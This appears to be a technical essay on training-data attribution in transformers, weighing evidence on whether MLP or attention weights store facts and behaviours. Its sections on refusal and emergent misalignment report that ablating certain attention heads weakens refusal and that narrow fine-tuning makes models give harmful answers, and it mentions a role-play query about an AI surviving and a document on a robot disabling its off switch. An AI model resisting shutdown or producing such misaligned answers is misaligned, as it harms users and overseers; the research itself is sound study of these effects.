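ROME seemed to confirm causal tracing, since its edits worked well at layers where tracing had found large effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one through the MLP layers, and used ROME to overwrite it at different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work better at layers with larger tracing effects.

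Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely helped predict editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, although tracing placed many facts outside the range that ROME and its successor normally edit. When they also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the task more like tracing, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

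Tracing has a fair defence, much of it from Hase and colleagues themselves. They conclude that tracing shows where activations carry factual information, not where an edit works best. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, so they partly predicted that edits would succeed at many layers. Their comparison used averages over many facts, which can agree even when the results for individual facts don't.

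Even when averaged, tracing effects and editing success agree only in some models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a fault in the tracing method probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation.

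Tracing a single fact gives less stable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third.

Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers, so their experiment can't show whether attention stores facts. It does undermine the use of successful edits to confirm where facts are stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem in attention, though they studied truthfulness rather than facts. The best edit they found at 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting changes to those heads. However, the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control an output, but many other locations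 may be able to control it too.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object to calling the contents of MLPs knowledge. They dispute the claim that a few MLP neurons hold each fact. Using the method behind that claim, they found a neuron in the language model BERT for singular determiners such as "this" and another for plural ones such as "these". Grammar was about as localised as facts, and in the same layers. But suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between right and wrong forms. The split between MLPs at the subject and attention at the end didn't appear in causal traces of grammatical sentences, or in many traces of facts.

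They also found that ROME's edits are brittle. After an edit making Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is weaker evidence against storage than it looks, because models that learn "A is B" in ordinary training often fail on "B is A" too, so a fact can be stored in only one direction. The grammar results matter more for attribution, because if MLPs hold general patterns of which words follow which, a high MLP-only score may reflect shared wording patterns as well as a shared fact.

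### Storing facts in attention weights

Training models without MLPs is a more direct test of whether they need MLPs to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained models on them from scratch. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits of information it must have stored.

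A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight. Models with smaller MLPs, or none, stored about the same amount per weight. A model without MLPs holds less in total because it has fewer weights.

This alone doesn't show that attention stores facts when MLPs are available, but a rough calculation from the same results suggests it does. MLP weights make up about two thirds of a standard GPT-2 block, so if they held everything in a model storing 2 bits per weight overall, each would need to hold 3 bits. None of the GPT-2 models trained on these biographies exceeded 2.3 bits per weight. The calculation ignores embeddings and applies only to models filled to capacity, but Allen-Zhu and Li also conclude that MLP layers are unlikely to be the only place facts are stored.

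With 100 exposures per fact, removing the MLPs lowered capacity per weight by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them made almost no difference. This favours MLP-only scoring somewhat, since people usually want to trace facts that appear in few documents. But the result is about how quickly models without MLPs learn, and a normal model can still store part of a rare fact in attention.

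Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how attention could store facts. They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial fact task if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In the attention-only construction, the query and key matrices pick out the subject and the relation from irrelevant words. The value and output matrices then turn each into a blend of its possible answers. For example, "France" gives a blend of everything the model knows about France, "capital" gives a blend of every capital, and "Paris" scores highest because it is in both.

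The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. But when Nichani and colleagues trained small models on 1,024 facts, they could replace MLP weights with attention weights and still get nearly perfect accuracy, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant words. The paper leaves open whether large language models store particular facts this way.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) supports this with evidence from adding synthetic facts to different sets of a language model's weights. For the same budget, attention absorbed almost as much as the full MLP (scores of 117 and 118). The down-projection alone, the MLP matrix that ROME edits, scored only 72. Attention also absorbed more per point lost on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. On a real corpus, however, a further result held for MLP weights but not for attention.

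### Where the model recalls a fact and where training writes it

Even if tracing is right that the MLPs at the subject's last token supply most of a fact during recall, a document teaching the fact may not have most of its gradient there. A matrix's gradient depends only on the matrix's inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so the gradient can be large even if the matrix currently contributes nothing to the fact.

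GPT-J makes the difference easy to see. Its attention and MLP layers work side by side and add their outputs to the same running vector:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\text{attention}(x)+\text{MLP}(x)$$

At a given token and layer, a small change to the attention output has exactly the same effect on everything that follows as the same change to the MLP output, so the two output matrices have the same gradient at their outputs. When tracing shows a large effect for the MLP and a small one for attention, a major reason is that the subject's identity changes the MLP's output more. A small tracing effect for attention is therefore no reason to expect a small gradient on its output matrix.

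A toy example shows how using only MLP weights can distort the ranking. The model's output is y = m·u + a·v, where m is an MLP weight, a is an attention weight, and u and v are their inputs. With m = 1 and a = 0, the MLP produces the entire output for a query with u = v = 1, so tracing would attribute none of it to attention. But the gradient of y with respect to (m, a) is (u, v) = (1, 1). The model makes the same error on two documents, one with inputs (2, 0) and the other with (1, 3). Leaving out the shared error factor, their MLP-only dot products with the query are 2 and 1, so the first document ranks higher. With both weights included, the dot products are 2 and 4, so the second ranks higher.

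Large models already show some sign of this mismatch. Grosse and colleagues found that influence on simple factual completions is mainly in the upper layers, although tracing points to the middle layers.

Comparing a model's weights before and after it learns a fact is more relevant to attribution. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented film casts, then copied chosen weights from each fine-tuned model into its original version to see which ones transferred the new facts. They argue that replacing activations, as tracing does, can't show whether a component added the information or passed it along, because an activation contains everything that earlier layers put into it.

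Using all the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly the full effect of fine-tuning, while using them everywhere else recovered almost nothing. Nief and colleagues then separated the facts from the general task by training one model on the tested facts and another on sentences of the same form without them. In Gemma and Llama 3, using the first model's MLP weights and attention output matrix in the second model at the last token transferred most of the learned facts. Leaving out the output matrix lowered accuracy markedly, which surprised the researchers, but the query, key and value matrices made little difference.

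This is a serious problem for MLP-only scoring of fine-tuned facts, because the score leaves out a matrix that holds some of the new information. The problem may also be larger in newer models, because recall at the last token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL, the model used for the original tracing results. However, all the models were fairly small and learned mainly from templated text, so pretraining could distribute facts differently.

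The softmax function in attention could explain why the query and key matrices play a small role. It turns their match scores into proportions, and the proportion p given to a token changes with that token's score at the rate p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a head gives nearly all its attention to the right token, new documents therefore produce little gradient on its query and key matrices. This factor doesn't shrink the gradients on the value and output matrices. A researcher who lacks the compute to include all the attention weights could therefore start by adding the output matrices, which make up only about 5% of Qwen2.5-7B.

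That option suits a model that can already find the relevant words. Earlier in training, the model also has to learn from documents where to find them. Nichani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention model, the weights for relations grow first while those for subjects stay close to zero. At that stage, the model responds to a question about the capital of France with some country's capital, and it learns the right one later. Documents about other countries can therefore contribute to the final answer by training the model to respond to "capital" with the name of a capital city. Tracing the finished model shows the combined result of these stages but doesn't show which documents shaped which weights.

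Tracing is useful evidence for attribution in the narrow case where the query is a short statement about a named subject, the model already attends to the right words, and the documents differ mainly in what they teach the MLPs about that subject. Strong recall through an MLP then gives some reason to expect informative gradients there. It gives no reason to expect uninformative gradients in attention, which would be needed to justify leaving attention out. Tracing results from GPT-2 are a poor basis for choosing which weights to include when documents teach the model how to find or extract a fact, when the model family relies more on attention, or when the query is about a skill or disposition.

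## Where transformers store skills and behaviours

The case for scoring only MLP weights rests on research on where models store facts. Safety researchers often want to trace behaviours instead, such as copying a pattern, refusing a request or playing a character. Grosse and colleagues, for example, traced a role-play about shutdown through MLP weights. There is at least as much evidence that attention stores these behaviours as there is that MLPs do.

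### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the head attends back to the first mention and makes "Okafor" more likely to come next. Because it copies from earlier in the text, it also works on random sequences that never appeared in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, meaning a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

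Induction heads copy tokens with the help of a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head's query and key matrices match the current token against these marks, and its value and output matrices copy the token at the matching position forward. An MLP couldn't do this alone, because it processes each token separately.

Removing induction heads removes the ability to learn patterns from the prompt, at least in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models learned to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance, while a 3-billion-weight model did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads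 made little difference.

Suppose the query is a model copying a random string. A document full of repeated XML tags can teach the model both what XML looks like and how to look back for an earlier match. Attention matrices store much of the ability to look back, so an MLP-only score could favour documents that contain similar characters over documents that taught the model to copy.

### Tracing a skill through one attention head

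Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did the reverse of MLP-only scoring. They chose one attention head and computed an influence function on that head's weights alone. In place of an ordinary query they used a probe, which measures how strongly the head itself promotes the correct next token in repeated random sequences. The score for an induction head is a sum of three terms:

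$$\text{score}=\text{score}_{QK}+\text{score}_{V}+\text{score}_{O}$$

The query and key matrices share a term because they affect the model only through the product of their outputs. Separate curvature blocks would set the interaction between them to zero, so Chen and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to the two matrices stacked together.

They also computed the scores on checkpoints from the period when the head was forming. The choice of checkpoint may matter as much as the choice of weights. Since a fully formed head has small query and key gradients, even a score computed over all the finished model's weights could miss the documents that led the head to copy.

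The researchers tested the scores by retraining models with 14 to 160 million weights. Ignoring the gradients of the highest-scoring documents, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the attention head. Duplicating those documents made it form sooner. Doing the same with random documents had little effect. The top documents included LaTeX, XML, database rows and apparent junk such as "AczgAczgAczg", which makes sense for a head that learns from repetition.

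A score computed from attention weights alone can find documents that teach a skill. But the main comparison was with random documents, so it doesn't show how much worse an MLP-only score would have done.

The experiment also suggests that even a perfect list of the ten most responsible documents would explain little about where a skill like induction came from. The retrained models eventually reached similar induction scores, and the head kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples in the critical period. The high-scoring documents changed how fast the skill appeared, but the model could learn it from almost any large sample of text.

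Documents that scored highly for one induction head tended to score highly for the others, and deleting or duplicating those documents affected the other heads too, so one head could reasonably represent the rest. But the method deliberately excludes a document's indirect effects through earlier layers, including its effects through the head that marks each token with its predecessor. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads stopped copying during training while others seemed to take over, so a researcher who follows a single head may lose track of the skill.

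### Refusal and broad misbehaviour

Attention heads also matter for refusal. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) found that switching off certain heads in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b made harmful requests succeed significantly more often, with minimal effect on helpfulness. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a reasoning model answering with its reasoning section left empty. Some heads attended to that empty section when the request was harmful, and removing them weakened refusal more than removing random heads.

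Emergent misalignment is a broader change in behaviour, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) produced it in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with three datasets, using adapters on the attention and MLP matrices. For each fine-tuned model, they found a direction in the activations that separates misaligned from aligned answers, then ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model along that direction. They then replaced the outputs of the top five with those from the original model. The table gives the share of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

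| Fine-tuning data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers each, but the finance and sports effects were large.

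Haseeb and Tahir warn against concluding that fine-tuning put the misbehaviour in those heads, because a head's output also changes when training alters the layers below it. Nief and colleagues made much the same point about causal tracing.

### One small adapter can be enough

Emergent misalignment doesn't need changes throughout the model. In 2025, Turner and colleagues produced it with adapters as small as rank one on a single MLP matrix. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, list rank-one adapters and models with under a billion weights among the minimal settings in which it appears. A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix W to

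$$\hat W=W+b\,a^{\top}$$

A rank-one adapter on a weight matrix measures how far the matrix's input points along one direction, a, and adds that amount of another direction, b, to the output. On an MLP output matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter has about 22,500 trained parameters, compared with 68 million in the matrix itself.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that separately fine-tuned models develop similar misalignment directions, and that an intervention derived from one model can suppress misalignment in another. This helps explain why such a small adapter works. If the model already has a direction for villainous or harmful characters, the adapter only has to push activations along it.

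These results don't support MLP-only scoring, because the researchers froze everything except one MLP matrix. Changing that matrix was sufficient to produce the behaviour, but ordinary training could also change other weights. Consider a model with output y = u + 3w, where both weights start at zero and training aims for y = 1. If both weights can move, gradient descent moves w three times as fast as u and stops at u = 0.1 and w = 0.3, so w supplies 90% of the output. If w is frozen, u rises to 1 and supplies all of it, so u is sufficient even though it supplies only 10% when both weights are trained.

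The adapter experiment shows that an MLP matrix can learn the behaviour, but not whether MLP matrices do learn it during ordinary fine-tuning. A better test would be to copy the fine-tuned model's attention weights and MLP weights into the original model separately, as Nief and colleagues did for facts, and see which reproduce the behaviour.

Studies disagree about how reliably emergent misalignment appears. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights, using rank-32 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices, and found it in all four at rates from 17% to 35%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and reports that it was concentrated in models above 200 billion weights. Differences in the data may explain some of this disagreement. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect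 but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. They also found that abrupt changes in the adapter weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently track behaviour. Inspecting the adapter therefore may not reliably show when or where the model learned to misbehave.

### Does knowing the location help unlearning?

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If knowledge sits in identifiable weights, changing only those weights should remove it with the least damage. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this by choosing the storage location themselves:

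1. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, holding back 10% of the data.
2. They trained it on the held-back data while updating only a random 10% of the MLP value vectors, the rows of each MLP's second matrix.
3. They tried to remove that knowledge by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Knowing the right vectors gave no reliable advantage across four unlearning methods on Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. With one method on Llama, the score for balancing forgetting and retention (higher is better) was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others. Hase and colleagues had found much the same for fact editing, but the tracing method in that work could have been picking the wrong place, whereas the researchers here knew the right one.

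Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They trained 1- and 7-billion-weight models on invented people's personal details, and let the details of each group of people update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, in both attention and the MLPs. Judging by the models' answers, existing unlearning methods seemed to work, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the details. A simple gradient method directed at the right weights erased the details and withstood those attacks.

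The two results are compatible if suppressing an answer is easier than erasing it. A change in many places can stop a model from giving an answer even though the original weights still hold the information. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting mainly through the model's outputs, whereas Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover what the model had supposedly forgotten. For a similar reason, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) had proposed editing the MLPs that look up a fact instead of the parts that extract it later, because an attacker might find another way to extract whatever remains.

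Overlap between pieces of knowledge matters as well as location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. Models whose unwanted knowledge shared less structure with their other knowledge lost less of what they should have kept. A local edit may therefore give a poor result because of this overlap, even when the edit is in the right place.

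The weights that matter for attribution are the ones that training on the document changed. Even robust erasure in LACUNA doesn't show where ordinary training would have stored the details, because the researchers chose where to store them in advance.

### Concept Influence

An ordinary influence function estimates which training documents made a particular string of words more likely. This is awkward for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which can take many forms, because the top-ranked documents may match the query's wording or topic rather than the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the document side of the formula and replaces the query with a direction in the model's activations.

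Let a_ℓ(x) be the activation at layer ℓ when the model processes an example x of the behaviour, and let v be a direction that represents the behaviour. The dot product v·a_ℓ(x) measures how strongly the behaviour is present. With c as the gradient of that dot product with respect to the weights, the score is

$$\text{concept score}=c^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r$$

A high score means training on the document would push the activation further along v. The method takes its examples from the fine-tuned model's own answers, ranks them by how strongly they show the trait, and averages the gradients of the top few.

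The formula also limits which weights can affect the score. An activation at layer 20 can't depend on weights in later layers, so their entries in c are zero, and with EK-FAC they add nothing to the score. Kowal and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 of 32 in Llama3.1-8B. For Llama, this excludes about half the blocks, including any weights there that learned to turn the internal trait into words.

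The paper also derives versions that take less compute. Replacing the curvature matrix with the identity reduces the score to a dot product of gradients. If the matrix that links the weights' effects on the two texts is also set to the identity, the weights drop out of the formula, and the score compares v with the gradient at the activation. Projection Difference approximates that gradient by subtracting the activation for the model's own answer from the activation for the training answer. Vector Filter skips the subtraction and takes the dot product of v with the training example's activation. The paper calls these first-order approximations, but it gives little reason to expect the linking matrix to be close to the identity.

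#### Comparison with ordinary influence functions

The main experiments used four fine-tuning datasets, which covered biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was benign and half was misaligned. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained the model and had another model rate its answers for "evil" or sycophancy.

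Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. It also beat ordinary influence functions for sycophancy and on Llama, although Projection Difference did better than both for sycophancy on two of the Qwen datasets. Training on the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on the selected subset gave about ten times that score.

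One query about revenge also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When the researchers grouped training examples by topic, ordinary influence functions favoured legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence favoured conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression, topics closer to what someone investigating an "evil" answer would look for.

Concept Influence doesn't save compute by itself. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence functions, 142 for Projection Difference and 57 for Vector Filter. The first two times exclude preparing the inverse curvature matrix.

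The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also reached 67, with an evil score of 0.8, the best result of any method. When the researchers kept very little data, Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better once they kept more than 10%.

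#### What this implies for leaving out weights

Unless stated otherwise, both gradient methods in these experiments used only self-attention weights. Kowal and colleagues found that these worked about as well as MLP weights or a mixture of the two, and needed much less memory. Because both methods had this restriction, the gain over ordinary influence functions came mainly from a better description of the behaviour, and it doesn't show that restricting the weights helps.

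Attention and MLP weights performed similarly, which undermines the idea that MLP weights are the natural choice for attributing behaviour, but doesn't show that the two rankings agree. Half of each dataset was misaligned, so the two scores could rank quite different examples highest, and filtering by either would still remove mostly harmful ones. Such differences would matter much more in a search for a few influential documents among millions.

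Vector Filter is the most restricted method, because it uses only the activation that represents the behaviour and ignores how training changes the weights. It worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with bad medical advice and evil answers. On the mathematics mistakes it sometimes failed completely, while the gradient methods did better. A wrong sum may not activate the model's representation of evil, even if training on many wrong sums makes its later answers more evil.

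Vetter and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, in which documents strongly activated a harmful direction but didn't produce the behaviour. They searched a million web pages for text that activated such directions and mostly found passages about villains, domination and manipulation. They then turned the best matches into prompts and responses, keeping the human-written content, and fine-tuned on them. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. When they fine-tuned on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same pages, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned and fewer than a tenth were incoherent. Pairs written from random pages led to 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model at the same learning rate. Both the topic of the pages and the form of the training text therefore contributed to the misbehaviour,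 but ranking by activation had not picked up the effect of form.

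## Rankings from part of a model compared with rankings from more of it

Comparing restricted and fuller rankings from the same model is a more direct test of what a restricted score misses than evidence about where models store facts and behaviours. In large models, researchers have mainly compared layers near the bottom, middle and top, and have done far less to test the effect of leaving out attention.

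### Influence at different depths of a large model

Grosse and colleagues did the first large-scale layer-by-layer study, on their model with 52 billion weights. An EK-FAC score is a sum with one term per weight matrix, so they could measure the influence through any group of layers by adding that group's terms. They split the layers into nine groups by depth and looked at the 500 highest-scoring 512-token training sequences for each of 50 randomly selected queries. Averaged over these 25,000 scores, every group contributed nearly the same amount.

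This is a good argument against scoring only the last layer, as many earlier studies did, because most of the influence passes through other layers. But we can infer little from it about how the ranking would change, since the scored layers' share of the influence doesn't limit the error in their ranking. The 500 sequences for each query were also the ones with the highest totals, so a sequence with a large positive term at one depth and negative terms elsewhere could easily have missed the list.

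Influence was spread much less evenly across layers for individual queries than it was on average. For memorised quotes, such as the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, and for simple facts, such as what water is made of, most of the influence was in the upper layers. For a maths word problem, a binary search program and a translation into Mandarin, it was mostly in the middle layers. For role-play queries, it was also mainly in the middle, with some at both ends. Differences like these can cancel out in an average. If half the queries had all their influence in the upper half of the model and the rest had all of it in the lower half, the average would be flat.

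The pattern was less consistent in a model with 810 million weights. Quotes and simple facts still depended on the upper layers and translation on the middle ones, but maths and code showed no clear pattern. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the smaller model understands these subjects less well. For a word problem about selling hair clips, one of its top-ranked training sequences was a legal text about the clips on an elevator cable. A choice of layers that works in a small model may therefore fail in a large one, which is a problem because researchers can most easily test such choices in small models.

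### Top documents from one third of the layers

Grosse and colleagues then ranked training sequences using only the lower, middle or upper third of the layers. They show the top result for two queries. In "superintelligent", a role-play query, the assistant's answer includes "to survive and thrive". In "inflation", the model completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index".

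| Layers counted | Top document for "superintelligent" | Top document for "inflation" |
|---|---|---|
| Upper third | A business text about organisations that learn fast enough to survive and thrive | An explanation of how India measures retail inflation with its Consumer Price Index |
| Middle third | An essay on why a robot sent to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch | A list of economic indicators, such as the trade deficit and consumer confidence |
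| Lower third | An article that mentions fake "superintelligent" video and speculates about the future of humans | A report on the US Consumer Price Index for July 2018 |

The choice of layers clearly changed which document ranked first. Using all the MLP layers gave yet another top document for "inflation", a set of economics study questions that mentions that the Consumer Price Index is one of the most common measures of inflation. Using any one third of the layers alone would have identified a different source.

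It's harder to say which ranking was better. For the role-play, the document from the middle layers most resembles an explanation of the behaviour, while those from the upper and lower layers share words with the query. Grosse and colleagues found that the middle layers' matches were generally the most abstract. But the middle-layer document for "inflation" doesn't mention the Consumer Price Index, so the model could hardly have learned that answer directly from it. The documents from the upper and lower layers both mention it.

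Grosse and colleagues say these results agree with earlier work that located knowledge in the middle layers. I think the "inflation" example is evidence against this, if knowledge means a specific fact. A document on the same theme may still contribute, for instance by teaching the model which economic terms belong together, but nobody retrained the model to test this.

A filter may also have affected the examples. By default, Grosse and colleagues skip sequences whose influence comes from very few tokens, because these often look irrelevant. They list the influence of each token in a vector *a* and discard the sequence if

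$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_1}>\frac{2}{3}$$

If n tokens share the influence equally, this ratio is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The filter therefore removes sequences where one or two tokens account for nearly all the influence. Middle-layer influence tended to involve more tokens, so the filter probably removed fewer sequences for those layers. Without the filter, the upper and lower layers might have produced even more superficial matches.

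The restricted rankings also covered only documents that the wider scan had picked out. To save computation, Grosse and colleagues rescored only the top 10,000 sequences from scans of at least 10 million. A sequence that scored very highly on the middle third of the layers but poorly overall could not appear. If the three thirds contributed independently to the total score, and each contribution followed the same normal distribution, about six of the true top ten for any one third would be missing from the 10,000.

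The actual loss was probably smaller, because influence scores have heavier tails than a normal distribution. A sequence with an extreme score on one third of the layers would usually have a high total too. Still, the shortlist makes restricted rankings look more like the wider ranking than they would in a fresh search, so the table, if anything, understates the differences.

Every score in this study used only MLP weights, which is a bigger limitation for the question of attention. The "upper third" score used the MLP matrices in the upper third of the layers, and the wider score used all of them. The study therefore tests the effect of depth, not the effect of leaving out attention. It does give some reason to worry about leaving out attention, because if different documents rank highest when scored with MLP matrices at different depths, it would be surprising if attention matrices, which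 do a different job, always gave the same top documents as the MLPs.

### Whether the validation could have detected missing attention

Grosse and colleagues did validate their scores, and the result can look like evidence that MLP weights are enough. They compared the scores with the narrower effect that influence functions estimate, known as the proximal Bregman response function:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D\big(h(\theta,x_i),h(\theta_s,x_i)\big)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

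Here θ_s is the trained model's weights, h gives the model's outputs, and D measures how far the outputs have moved. The last term penalises large changes to the weights. An influence score with damping λ linearly approximates the effect of this change on the query.

For the 810-million-weight model, Grosse and colleagues estimated the true answer by running many training steps on this objective. For five queries, including "shutdown" and "inflation", they measured how well the influence scores correlated with this estimate over 500 training sequences. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, an older and much slower iterative method, and better than a plain dot product of gradients.

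What this shows about attention depends on which weights could change during those training steps. The paper's method section treats attention, embedding and normalisation weights as fixed, but the validation appendix doesn't say whether they were also fixed for the target. It describes the set-up for the small networks, which had no attention layers, and says only that the language model's was similar.

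If the target also held attention fixed, the validation tests how well EK-FAC approximates the effect of changing the MLP weights. It can't detect anything lost by leaving attention out, because the scores and the target both leave it out. In the earlier example with documents A, B and C, the MLP-only score would have a correlation of 1 with such a target, even though it ranks the documents in the reverse of the full order.

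If all the weights could move, the validation is more informative. Any effect that passed through attention would be in the target but not in the score, which would tend to lower the correlation. A high correlation would therefore be evidence that the omission did little harm for those five queries. But I think the method section makes it more likely that the attention weights were frozen, so the validation shouldn't count as support for leaving out attention.

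Even with all the weights free, this test would provide little evidence about the top of the ranking, because a random sample of 500 sequences has only about a 5% chance of including any from the top 0.01%.

Grosse and colleagues tested two other shortcuts by comparing the approximate score with the fuller one in the same model. They compressed the query gradients to rank 32, which greatly reduces the memory the gradients need, and found the resulting error negligible. They also split the tables used for each curvature block into smaller pieces, which lowered the correlation between the two scores only slightly. A similar check for attention would have required fitting EK-FAC to the attention matrices of at least one model.

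### A direct test of leaving out attention

Bao and colleagues ran such a check in 2025 on a model with only 1.18 million MLP weights and 0.39 million attention weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than the largest model above. As a reference, they used influence scores from conjugate gradient, an iterative method that can solve for the effect of the curvature matrix without splitting it into blocks. Conjugate gradient takes far too much compute for large models but is practical at this size.

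Bao and colleagues found that EK-FAC scores had a rank correlation of 0.612 with the reference when attention was included and 0.523 with MLP weights alone. Attention made up 25% of the analysed weights but only 14.5% of the influence. They conclude that leaving attention out causes no substantial loss.

Even with attention included, EK-FAC fell 0.388 short of perfect agreement, and leaving attention out widened that gap by only 0.089. A researcher with a limited budget might therefore gain more from a better approximation of the curvature matrix than from adding attention.

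But the same numbers can also be read as showing a substantial improvement. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. By this measure, the MLP-only ranking accounts for 27% of the variation in the reference ranking, and the ranking with attention accounts for 37%. Adding a quarter of the weights raised that share by more than a third.

The figure of 14.5% also needs care. It is exactly the relative fall in the correlation:

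$$\frac{0.612-0.523}{0.612}\approx 0.145$$

If this is where the figure comes from, it isn't a share of influence in the ordinary sense, because two parts of a model with nearly the same information could each account for a large share of the influence, yet removing either would barely lower the correlation.

The comparison tests the effect of leaving out attention only if the reference includes attention. The improved agreement after adding attention to the score suggests that it does. If the reference covered only MLP weights, the extra terms would have had nothing to match and would normally have made the agreement worse. If the reference does include attention, it estimates the full score for these weights, and the MLP-only score is further from it. Neither number measures how well either score predicts the effect of retraining.

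Surprisingly, the two correlations barely constrain how similar the MLP-only and fuller rankings are to each other. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the same reference, their correlation with each other must lie between

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\quad\text{and}\quad ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With a = 0.612 and b = 0.523, the range is −0.35 to 0.99, so the two rankings could be anywhere from moderately opposed to almost identical. Strong disagreement is unlikely because both rankings include the same MLP terms, but these numbers don't rule it out. The numbers also don't show how many of the top ten documents appear in both rankings.

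How much the gap of 0.089 matters also depends on how much the correlations vary between queries and between training runs. If the gap appeared for nearly every query, leaving out attention would consistently lower the correlation. If including attention instead raised the correlation a lot for some queries and lowered it for others, the gap would matter more to anyone investigating a single output, since they couldn't tell from the average which kind of query they had.

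The experiment may also understate what attention learns, because every score in it uses the same linear formula. Grosse and colleagues point out that this formula can't model learning that requires several weight matrices to change together in a nonlinear way, and they give induction heads as an example. In a model with output y = w₂w₁x and both weights at zero, raising both weights would change the output, but the gradient on each is zero, so every document gets a score of zero. Adding attention weights to an influence score therefore captures only the part of their role that shows up in gradients.

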